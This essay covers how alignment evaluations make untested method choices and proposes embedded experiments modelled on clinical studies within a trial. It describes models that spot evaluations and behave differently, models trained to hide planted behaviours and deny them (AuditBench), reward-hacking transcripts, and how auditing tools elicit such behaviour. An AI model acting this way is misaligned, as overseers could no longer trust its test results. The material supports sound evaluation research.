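# Testing the methods of alignment evaluations with embedded experiments

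## Alignment evaluations, their untested choices, and the idea of an embedded experiment

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers or users intend, including whether it avoids harmful, deceptive or unauthorised acts. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Others use red-teaming, in which a person or a second AI system tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games, including a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on tests like these, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

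Every alignment evaluation involves many small decisions about method, such as how to word the instructions to red-teamers, which questions to ask, and what counts as a failure. These decisions can change the result, but evaluators rarely test which options work better. Clinical researchers had much the same problem with medical trials, and they responded by running small comparisons of trial methods, often randomized, inside trials that were going ahead anyway. An embedded experiment applies this idea to AI evaluations. It is a self-contained comparison of two or more ways of doing one step of an evaluation, run while that evaluation goes on. The real evaluation that contains it is called the host evaluation.

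### One evaluation from start to finish

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic researchers released in December 2025, is a good example because they published so many of their settings. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to measure, among other things, self-preferential bias, the tendency of a model to favour itself when choosing between options. The models they tested are a year old and have successors, but anyone building an evaluation today still has to go through the same steps.

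Building an alignment evaluation starts with a written description of the behaviour. For self-preference, whoever writes it has to decide whether a refusal to answer counts as fairness or as a non-answer, and the score depends on that decision. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when they allowed it more reasoning, with the biggest drop between the medium and high settings. The bias fell because the model became more likely to notice the conflict of interest and refuse to judge its own option, not because it chose more even-handedly.

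Next, someone has to write or collect the items, which are the questions or situations that the model being tested will face. Bloom has a language model write them, so the evaluator must choose which language model to use and which examples to show it. In a side experiment on political bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral queries, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model in the comparison. Adding charged examples to the brief pushed the queries toward both ends of the political spectrum. The evaluator also chooses how varied the items should be. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios contains ten distinct ideas and four variations on each.

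Red-teaming evaluations require instructions for the testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions vary along thirteen dimensions. Some are just a request to make the AI behave badly, while others name a risk area and divide it into subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The choice of tester can also affect the results. In Bloom, the tester is a language model that simulates the user and any tools. Gupta and colleagues had four models act as the tester in the same scenarios. The targets included a model with a hidden instruction to behave oddly and an ordinary version of the same model. For one oddity, the scores of these two targets differed by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the tester, and by about six points with the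 other testers.

Evaluators run the model through a harness, the software and settings that deliver each item and read the answer. Harness settings include the reasoning allowance that changed Sonnet 4's self-preference, the maximum length of a conversation, and the model's access to tools.

A judge, either a person or a language model, then uses written criteria, called a rubric, to decide whether each output counts as a failure. Bloom's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of eleven candidate judges with their own labels for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical ordering), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers say they had refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both.

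The last choice is how to summarize the scores. Bloom's headline figure is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. It can also report the average score, and the two measures can differ on which model is worse. Suppose model A scores 6 on all 100 transcripts, while model B scores 1 on seventy of them and 10 on the other thirty. A has an elicitation rate of zero and an average of 6. B has a rate of 30% and an average of 3.7. An evaluator worried about rare, severe lapses will want the rate, but someone still had to choose 7 as the cutoff.

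### What the score measures

An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the number it obtains. The obvious narrow estimand for Bloom's elicitation rate is the share of all the conversations this configuration could generate that this judge would score at least 7. A developer might care more about how often the model will favour itself when real customers ask it to choose a product. The same hundred transcripts can give a fairly good estimate of the narrow quantity but a poor estimate of the broad one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how common a behaviour really is in the models they test.

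Two further terms come from measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether or not that result is right. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose a judge reviews 100 transcripts in which a model compares products, and the model unfairly favours its own product in 30 of them. The judge flags every transcript in which the model recommends its own product, including those where that product really was the best, for a total of 60. It flags the same 60 when run again, so its reliability is perfect. But its construct validity is poor, because it measures self-recommendation rather than bias, and its count is twice the true number.

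Bloom tested the reliability and validity of its judges separately. For reliability, it had each judge score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably. For validity, it compared the judges' scores with human labels, and Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper on language models as judges, argues that researchers adopted such judges widely before anyone had properly examined either property.

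*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways construct validity can fail. A measure may cover only part of the thing of interest, or it may pick up something irrelevant, such as fluency or length. A self-preference test made up entirely of product comparisons would be too narrow, while a judge that treated length as a sign of bias would be picking up something irrelevant.

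Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder threat to address. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them than they would in deployment. Repeating the test does not help, because a model that recognizes it and behaves well will do so on every run. The score will be stable, but it will only measure how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

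### How evaluators settle the choices now

The available evidence suggests that researchers choose their evaluation methods mostly by habit. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, write that researchers typically choose the prompt, rating scale and model for an LLM judge "intuitively". The best count of how often researchers check the resulting judge comes from Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Order in the Evaluation Court*. They used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed the set to 3,334 papers on generating text. Of these, 679 used a model as judge, and 254 of those explicitly compared the judge with human ratings.

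Papers that reported checking the model judge against people make up 37.4% of the papers with a model judge, or under 8% of all the text-generation papers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite the 8% as a share of the studies that use a model judge, which makes such checks look almost five times rarer than they were. Even so, more than six in ten papers with a model judge reported no check against people. The cost of collecting human ratings was not always the obstacle, because another 179 papers had both human and model ratings but did not compare them. In about three quarters of those papers, people and models had rated at least one of the same criteria. Where researchers did make the comparison, agreement was often poor on specific qualities, with a median correlation of around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence.

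These papers concern translation, summarising, dialogue and similar tasks, so they are indirect evidence about alignment evaluations, where checking could be more or less common. The habit of not checking seems to extend beyond judges. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers pick automatic metrics by "popularity or tradition", and a separate review of 445 benchmarks also found weaknesses in validity.

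Bengio and colleagues note that research has called into question whether red-teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. They write that the outcome can change significantly depending on who is on the team, what instructions it receives, how many rounds of attack it makes, and whether the model has access to tools. Any of these can also change which risks the exercise covers. The only work they cite for the doubt about reproducibility is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which described red-teaming as an unstructured procedure with undefined scope and found no unified protocol for reporting its results. That judgment is nearly three years old but still holds up fairly well. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2025, and the 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods concluded that two exercises aimed at the same system and the same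 class of harm may have almost nothing in common in their instructions.

Outsiders often cannot tell which choices a developer made. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) observes that developers' documents typically give scores, summaries or selected examples, but too little material for an independent researcher to rerun the evaluation. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies evaluated the model, but key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted.

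### Borrowing the study within a trial

Medical trials also rely on many customary choices. Researchers usually have little evidence when they decide how to word the leaflet that invites patients to join, whether to telephone people who ignore a letter, and how to train the staff who enter the data. A study within a trial, or SWAT, is a self-contained study embedded in a host trial to evaluate or explore different ways of carrying out one of these processes. The results can be disappointing. For example, a carefully user-tested leaflet was expensive to develop but recruited hardly any extra patients.

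A typical SWAT has six features, and each has a counterpart in an alignment evaluation.

| SWAT in a clinical trial | Embedded experiment in an alignment evaluation |
|---|---|
| Addresses an important uncertainty about how to run trials | Addresses an important uncertainty about method, such as whether worked examples help red-teamers find failures |
| Sits inside a host trial | Uses the host evaluation's own testers, items or transcripts |
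| Does not affect the host's scientific integrity, rationale or outcome measures | Does not disturb the host's purpose, its official score or the decisions that rest on that score |
| Has a formal protocol, as the host does | Has its own written plan, fixed before the results come in |
| Can run in one trial but suits several, together or in sequence | Can run in one evaluation, then again with other models, behaviours and organisations |
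| Informs future trials and sometimes the host itself | Informs the next evaluation and sometimes the current one |

Most of this carries over to alignment evaluations, but the requirement to leave the host's outcome measures alone is hard to meet. A clinical SWAT usually tests a procedure that supports the treatment comparison, such as recruitment or the return of questionnaires. In an alignment evaluation, many of the choices worth testing define the outcome measure itself. If the rubric changes halfway through, the official score no longer measures the same thing as it did at the start.

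It is fairly easy to compare two judging rubrics without affecting the host evaluation's headline result. The evaluators choose one rubric as the official one beforehand, apply both to every transcript, and leave the second set of scores out of the headline result. Comparing two versions of the instructions for human red-teamers is harder, because a tester who has read one version will remember it when trying the other. Splitting the testers into two groups avoids this problem, but if one version is much worse, half the team may miss failures that the host evaluation was meant to find.

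### What researchers have tried so far

A search of research preprints turned up no randomized comparison of methods inside a live alignment evaluation. One may exist elsewhere, perhaps in a developer's internal records. The closest published studies are controlled but were done outside live evaluations.

The closest match is the 2026 study of red-teaming instructions by Feffer and colleagues. Besides their review, they took five instruction templates from real exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They had an attacking model produce 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five target models, 22,500 attacks in all, with the attacker, the attack method and the judge held constant. Some properties of the instructions significantly predicted the attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have worked. The researchers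 regard the existence of an effect as "close to a foregone conclusion", given how sensitive language models are to wording, and they wanted to measure its size and find its causes.

The study's design unavoidably limits its use as a guide to live practice, because a language model carried out templates written for people. Human testers get bored, compare notes and ignore instructions they find silly, so an effect on the simulated attacker may shrink or reverse with human contractors. An embedded experiment would give the competing instructions to the testers already hired for the host evaluation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also worked outside any live evaluation, varying the judge's prompt, scale and model on sentences and question-answer pairs they had assembled for the purpose.

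AI evaluation already uses randomized trials, but usually not to compare methods of evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, to measure how access to AI affects their performance. An embedded experiment instead assigns testers, items or transcripts to different methods of evaluation.

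Random assignment also has an important limit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that randomisation in trials of AI systems addresses what caused an effect within the trial but leaves other questions of validity open. Suppose evaluators give worked examples to a random half of their red-teamers, and that half is judged to break the model far more often than chance would explain. The evaluators can conclude that the examples caused the difference, but they still have to find out whether the extra successes are real failures of the model or outputs that a lenient judge wrongly counted.

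## What clinical research learned by experimenting on its own methods

### START and the user-tested leaflet

People invited to join a medical trial receive an information leaflet that is often long and hard to follow. Researchers in a British programme called START (Systematic Techniques for Assisting Recruitment to Trials) tested whether a better leaflet would recruit more participants. They tailored a leaflet to each trial, tried it out on the kind of people who would receive it, and revised its content and layout in response. Trial teams then sent the people they were inviting either the new leaflet or the standard one, chosen at random.

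Tailoring the leaflet was a sensible thing to try, because only about half of trials reach their recruitment target and everyone who might join gets the leaflet. But a tailored leaflet is expensive to develop, so it has to bring in enough extra participants to justify the cost.

By 2018, the estimated gain in recruitment from an improved leaflet was 1 percentage point, based on more than 6,600 people, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −1 to 2 points. A gain of 2 points might be worth paying for in a large trial, so the question was still open. More trial teams then ran the same comparison, which made the estimate more precise. Parker, Mongelli and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, pooled six host trials with 27,805 people, on subjects from falls prevention to diabetic eye screening. Of the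 people who got the usual leaflet, 6.8% agreed to take part, against 7.2% of those who got the improved one. The pooled effect rounds to 0 points, with an interval from 0 to 1.

Parker and colleagues suggest that many people make up their minds before they read anything. In a leaflet experiment inside an Irish multiple sclerosis trial, 89.3% of participants said they had decided to consent before they received the leaflet. There is also evidence that user testing a leaflet helps people understand what they are agreeing to, though it does not make them more likely to agree. A team that cares about informed consent could therefore have good reason to pay for user testing.

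### Sixty-five strategies and five firm answers

The question about the leaflet is one of very few that this field has settled. Parker and colleagues published their review in September 2026 with Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. They found 91 randomised SWATs on recruitment, which tested 65 strategies, 49 of them only once, on at least 176,747 people. They rated the evidence as high-certainty for just five strategies, three of which make little or no difference to recruitment.

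| Strategy | Change in recruitment, in percentage points (95% interval) | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-label trial instead of a blinded trial with a placebo | +10 (8 to 12) | 3 | 9,004 |
| Telephone reminder to people who did not answer a posted invitation | +6 (3 to 9) | 2 | 1,450 |
| Letter or leaflet announcing the trial before the invitation | +1 (−1 to 2) | 2 | 5,376 |
| Link or QR code to multimedia information, added to the paper leaflet | 0 (−1 to 1) | 7 | 11,612 |
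| Tailored, user-tested leaflet instead of the usual one | 0 (0 to 1) | 6 | 27,805 |

The two strategies that improve recruitment are both hard to use. In an open-label trial, patients and doctors know who is getting which treatment. More people join such trials (49% against 39% in the three studies), but blinding protects the trial's result, and few teams will give it up to recruit more people. Many ethics committees see telephone reminders as cold-calling and often forbid them.

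Only 17 of the 91 studies reported cost data, and Parker and colleagues could work out a cost per extra recruit for just nine strategies. The estimates ranged from about £73, for telephoning people instead of texting them, to about £8,200, for increasing a cash payment. Nearly all are very uncertain. The reviewers call the whole record "thin gruel after 20 years of recruitment research". They blame researchers' preference for testing new ideas over repeating old tests, and ask for "less innovation and more replication".

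A recent study within a trial (SWAT) shows why a single study rarely settles a question. In *What is the impact on recruitment*, Miller, Hart and colleagues (2025) compared a one-page online leaflet with the standard four pages in a trial for people with inflammatory bowel disease. Of the people sent the short version, 17.8% joined, against 15.9% of those sent the long one. The interval around that difference runs from −0.3 to 4.2 percentage points, so the data do not rule out zero, though two extra recruits per hundred invitations would be useful to most trials. At these rates, a study needs about 11,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Miller and colleagues had 4,201, because that was how many people the host trial invited. The extra database and the statistician's time cost about £4,962.

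In *SWAT 116*, Arundel, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 29 hospitals and community health trusts either to add an infographic to the leaflet or to use the leaflet alone. At the infographic sites 51.7% of eligible patients joined, against 59.9% at the others, so the infographic seemed to put people off. But one infographic site had approached only 35% of its eligible patients, while every other site had approached more than 65%. For half of the patients that site did not approach, the recorded reason was that they were going to get the trial's treatment anyway. When the researchers adjusted for how many patients each site approached, most of the apparent harm disappeared. This result is only suggestive, because they made the adjustment after the fact, at a peer reviewer's suggestion. Pooling the study with the one earlier infographic SWAT gave an interval from a large loss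 of recruits to a modest gain.

Parker and colleagues also dropped 28 studies that earlier editions of their review had included. Those studies had asked people whether they would accept a hypothetical invitation to join a trial. People may respond differently to a real invitation, and the reviewers judged that there were now enough studies of real invitations to do without the 28.

### What a recruitment count leaves out

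Recruitment is easy to measure because a person either joins the trial or does not, and higher recruitment is better when a trial is short of patients. A recruitment SWAT can therefore show a team how to fill its trial, but not whether the trial's conclusion about the treatment will be correct. This is the main limit of the analogy with AI evaluation, where the important question is usually whether the measurement is right.

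Based on the open-label result, a team that looked only at recruitment would stop blinding its trials and recruit ten more patients for every hundred it approached. But if doctors who know which patients got the new drug rate those patients' outcomes more favorably, the trial will fill faster and give a less accurate result. Finding out whether doctors do this requires a different kind of study that tests how outcomes are measured.

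### Two assessors for the same patients

In some trials, one assessor knows which treatment each patient received, a second does not, and both judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Because both assessors judge essentially the same patients, differences between the patients cannot explain a gap between the two sets of results. But the assessments may differ in ways other than blinding. For example, the blinded assessor might work from photographs while the other sees the wound itself. The researchers found at least one possible problem of this sort in every trial, though none clearly affected the results.

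They summarised each trial with a ratio of odds ratios, which is the unblinded assessor's odds ratio divided by the blinded assessor's. Suppose 100 patients get a new treatment and 100 get standard care, and the blinded assessor counts 15 failures in the first group and 20 in the second. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, so the odds ratio is 15/85 divided by 20/80, or 0.71. The unblinded assessor counts five of the failures on the new treatment as successes and agrees about everyone else, so her odds ratio is 10/90 divided by 20/80, or 0.44. Dividing 0.44 by 0.71 gives 0.63, and any figure below 1 means that the unblinded assessor made the new treatment look better than the blinded one did. In this example, disagreement about five of the 200 patients doubles the gap in failures between the groups, from five to 10.

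The real trials gave results similar to the example. The average ratio was 0.64 (interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements offset one another, and in the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

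The unblinded assessors were more lenient with both groups, but especially with patients on the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. The bias can also favour the established treatment, as it strongly did in a trial that compared a new oral drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 to correct the results of other trials, since nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a particular case.

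Later reviews found the same tendency with other types of outcome. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on rating scales by 0.23 standard deviations. For outcomes that measure the time until an event, the ratio equivalent to Hróbjartsson's 0.64 was 0.73.

These studies compare unblinded assessors with blinded ones, not with the truth, since a blinded assessor can also be wrong about a wound. But there is good reason to trust the blinded assessment more, because blinding removes one known source of error and should add none. Without such a reason, the same data would show only that two assessors disagree.

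### Why comparisons between trials found little difference

In meta-epidemiology, the units of study are whole trials. Researchers take many meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of a similar treatment, and check whether the unblinded trials in each one report larger benefits than the blinded trials. The best-known recent example is MetaBLIND, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. In the 397 trials used to study the blinding of assessors for subjective outcomes, the researchers found almost no average difference, with an average ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Hróbjartsson helped to conceive and organise the study, and he and his co-authors write that the result surprised them.

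One likely reason for the conflict is that blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next patient would get. Because these flaws tend to occur together, a lack of blinding should look worse than it is. Other differences could hide its effect. Unblinded trials may more often be run under everyday conditions, where patients take their medicine less reliably and the treatment does less good, which could cancel out generous ratings from unblinded assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several trial features one at a time, but could not adjust for them together or for anything they had not measured.

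They also had to work out who was blinded, mostly from published reports, which often omit this. Misclassifying trials mixes the two groups and pulls the result towards no difference. Comparing only the trials whose status was certain would have avoided this, but there were too few of them.

The two kinds of study also average over different trials. MetaBLIND could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, which excludes fields where every trial is blinded because the risk of bias is obvious. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and those in the 2012 review mostly had subjective outcomes. The two studies therefore estimate different quantities, and both estimates could be right. An average near zero can also hide large biases in opposite directions. Moustgaard and colleagues looked for extra variation among the unblinded trials but had too little data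 to tell whether there was any.

The conflict is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The intervals from the 2012 review and MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both are compatible with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14%. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three reviews of trials with two sets of assessors and got 0.86, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.92. They also pooled 12 studies of assessor blinding without adjusting for other differences and got 0.82, an effect in the same direction. Their adjusted figure, 1.04, comes from a single study with the same numbers of trials and meta-analyses as MetaBLIND. They had moderate confidence in the comparisons within trials and very low confidence in the adjusted one.

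On balance, the trials with two assessors are better evidence that knowing the treatment can sway a judgment, because both assessors judge the same patients. MetaBLIND suggests that the typical effect may be smaller than 36%. Practice has not changed. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep blinding where they can, and *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) still treats it as a cornerstone of rigorous trials.

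### What carries over to AI evaluation

The most useful practice to borrow is having two assessors judge the same cases. An AI counterpart of MetaBLIND would compare attack success rates across published red-teaming exercises that used different judges. It would have all of MetaBLIND's problems, since teams that choose a stricter judge probably also choose different attacks and time limits. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by giving every transcript to both judges. They have an advantage over doctors here, because a transcript will not change between assessments as a wound might. When the judges are language models, the second set of scores also costs little.

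Evaluators should also be wary of relying on a judge's overall agreement with people, because it can hide errors that favor one model. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 transcripts and each misbehaves in 20 of them. If the judge misses ten of the first model's failures and gets everything else right, it is correct on 99.5% of the transcripts, but it reports half as many failures for the first model as for the second. To catch this, evaluators have to check the judge's errors separately for each model.

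Blinding will be harder to copy. An evaluator can delete a model's name from a transcript, but a judge may still recognise the model by its style, especially if the judge belongs to the same model family. Hróbjartsson and colleagues faced a similar problem in clinical trials and excluded those in which blinding had clearly failed, for example because ceramic material on an X-ray revealed the treatment.

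The case for testing real invitations also applies to red-teaming by people. In their experiment on instructions, Feffer and colleagues used a language model in place of hired testers, which is a little like asking patients to imagine an invitation. This objection mostly doesn't apply if the host evaluation already uses a language model as its attacker.

The slow pace of clinical research will suit alignment evaluations less well. The estimate for START's leaflet took eight years to narrow from "perhaps 2 points" to "at most 1". Parker and colleagues finished searching for studies in February 2023 and published in September 2026, and could reasonably argue that nothing published in between was likely to change their conclusions. Developers replace AI models far faster. A finding about how to question one model may not hold for its successor, so evaluators who want replications will need to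 run them on several models at about the same time. START's researchers set one useful precedent by planning from the beginning to run one comparison in many host trials.

Recruitment has no counterpart in an alignment evaluation. A new leaflet that brings in more patients has achieved what the trial team wanted, but a higher attack success rate does not necessarily mean a better evaluation, because a lenient judge can also raise it.

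## Choosing an outcome that shows which method measures better

Suppose evaluators apply two rubrics to the same 1,000 transcripts. The strict rubric flags 60 as failures, and the lenient one flags 30 of those 60. The choice of rubric matters, because it doubles the reported failure rate, but these results don't show which rubric is right. The 30 extra transcripts may be real failures that the lenient rubric misses, or they may be harmless. Scoring another 10,000 transcripts would measure the gap more precisely, but it still wouldn't show which rubric is right.

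A comparison like this is a sensitivity study, which varies a method and records how much the result changes. To learn which method measures better, evaluators also need a reference standard, the best available source of truth for checking both methods. In the clinical trials with two assessors, blinding gave researchers a good reason to trust one assessor over the other. Alignment evaluators rarely have such a simple basis for deciding, so they have to choose among several imperfect sources of truth, and the right choice depends on the evaluation's purpose.

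### Discovery and estimation

Some evaluations are meant to discover whether anyone can get the model to do something harmful, so that the developer can fix the problem before release. For these, the number of failures found is the right outcome, as long as someone confirms that the failures are real and counts near-copies of one failure only once. A red team that finds 12 distinct, confirmed failures in a week has done better than one that finds five, even if no ordinary user would ever type its prompts.

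Other evaluations are meant to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If a model lies about its tools in two of every 1,000 real conversations, a method that reports three per 1,000 is better than one that reports 30, even though the second reports more failures.

The two goals can lead to very different figures. OpenAI's published safety reports use a set of challenging prompts, which are real user conversations chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists the failure rates on these prompts beside the rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the relevant challenging prompts and in about 0.11% of ordinary replies, a ratio of about 60. For hateful content the ratio was nearly 150. For non-violent wrongdoing,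 the rate was 0.0% on the challenging prompts and about 0.011% in ordinary traffic, so no single correction factor could convert one set of rates into the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

The reverse mistake is to use a good estimating method for discovery. A random sample of ordinary conversations gives a good estimate of how often common failures occur. But if a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

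### Expert adjudication

Having experts read a flagged output is the most direct way to settle whether it is a real failure. In the two-rubric example, the experts would read the 30 disputed transcripts without knowing which rubric had flagged them. They should also read a random sample of the 940 that neither rubric flagged, since both rubrics may have missed the same failures.

Experts disagree too, sometimes on the point at issue. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders score 11 benchmarks on eight criteria. The coders gave the same score 92% of the time, and their kappa was 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But kappa was only 0.577 on one criterion, where the coders had trouble deciding whether a benchmark measured how a model handles an unclear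 request or only touched on it in passing. The researchers settled doubtful cases by taking the lower score. That rule is reasonable, but it makes the reference standard partly a convention, so a method that happened to share the convention would look more accurate than it was.

Evaluators can sometimes reuse other people's labels. MALT, a collection that Parikh and Wijk released in 2025, contains transcripts of AI agents doing software and research tasks, with labels for behaviours such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). It also includes harmless runs that reviewers checked. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, draws 167 hacking and 167 honest transcripts from MALT. An even split is convenient for comparing judges but can't show how common reward hacking is. In some of the transcripts, agents were prompted to misbehave, so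 a judge that detects this misbehaviour may do worse at detecting spontaneous misbehaviour.

Experts can usually tell that a model invented a citation, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the model has a lasting hidden tendency that these transcripts happened not to bring out.

### Models with planted behaviours

A planted-behaviour model avoids this problem because researchers trained the behaviour in and know what there is to find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for using such models, which is that when misalignment occurs naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

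In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used planted behaviours to compare auditing tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

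The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the fictional assistant had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. Some models only imitated evasive answers, while others also received a penalty for the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession make 56 models.

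An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to work out what was wrong with each model. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if a language-model judge matched any of them to the planted behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on each model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

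Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's reply. Each tool also has an assisted version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results.

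| What the investigator had | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of the same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

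The advantage of assisted text completion depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Since these models make up half the benchmark, its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the transcript-trained half. A model that learned its behaviour from documents seems to reproduce those documents when given raw text to continue. On transcript-trained models with the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with a different mix of models could have ranked the tools differently, so this ranking alone doesn't show that auditors should use assisted text completion.

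### A good tool in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator agent. Running the full agent is expensive, so they developed their tools with cheaper tests. In one, a judge who already knew the planted behaviour decided whether a tool's individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools that did well in such tests made little difference to the agent, and they suggest three reasons.

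Investigator agents often left useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never used it. Other tools distracted them. Investigators that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which investigators with chat alone almost never raised. They identified some behaviours that Petri had elicited but missed others that investigators with chat alone usually found. Sometimes investigators had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that grows steadily more peppy during a conversation, Petri's reports described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

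The outcome of an embedded experiment should therefore come at the end of the process that matters. If people or agents will use a tool to find problems, the outcome should be the problems they find with it. The size of the gap probably depends on the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model more than a year old, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less help.

The AuditBench outcome doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the investigator makes ten guesses with no penalty for the nine that are wrong. An evaluator comparing tools for real use would want to include some ordinary models and count the false alarms.

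Even a planted answer key can contain mistakes. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they had not meant to plant. In about a fifth of them, the model had finished its reply and then made up the user's next message. Nearly all of these came from models with the stronger training against confession. This happened because a bug had put user messages among the replies the models learned to produce. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. Without this check, the comparison between tools would have partly reflected how the bug affected each one.

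### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Nobody knows how closely a planted behaviour resembles one that emerges by accident during ordinary training. The most common worry is that planted behaviours are too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models with planted behaviours to that of the original models. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed the planted behaviour. Ordinary training covers many goals at once and would probably leave much fainter traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the data used to plant the behaviour.

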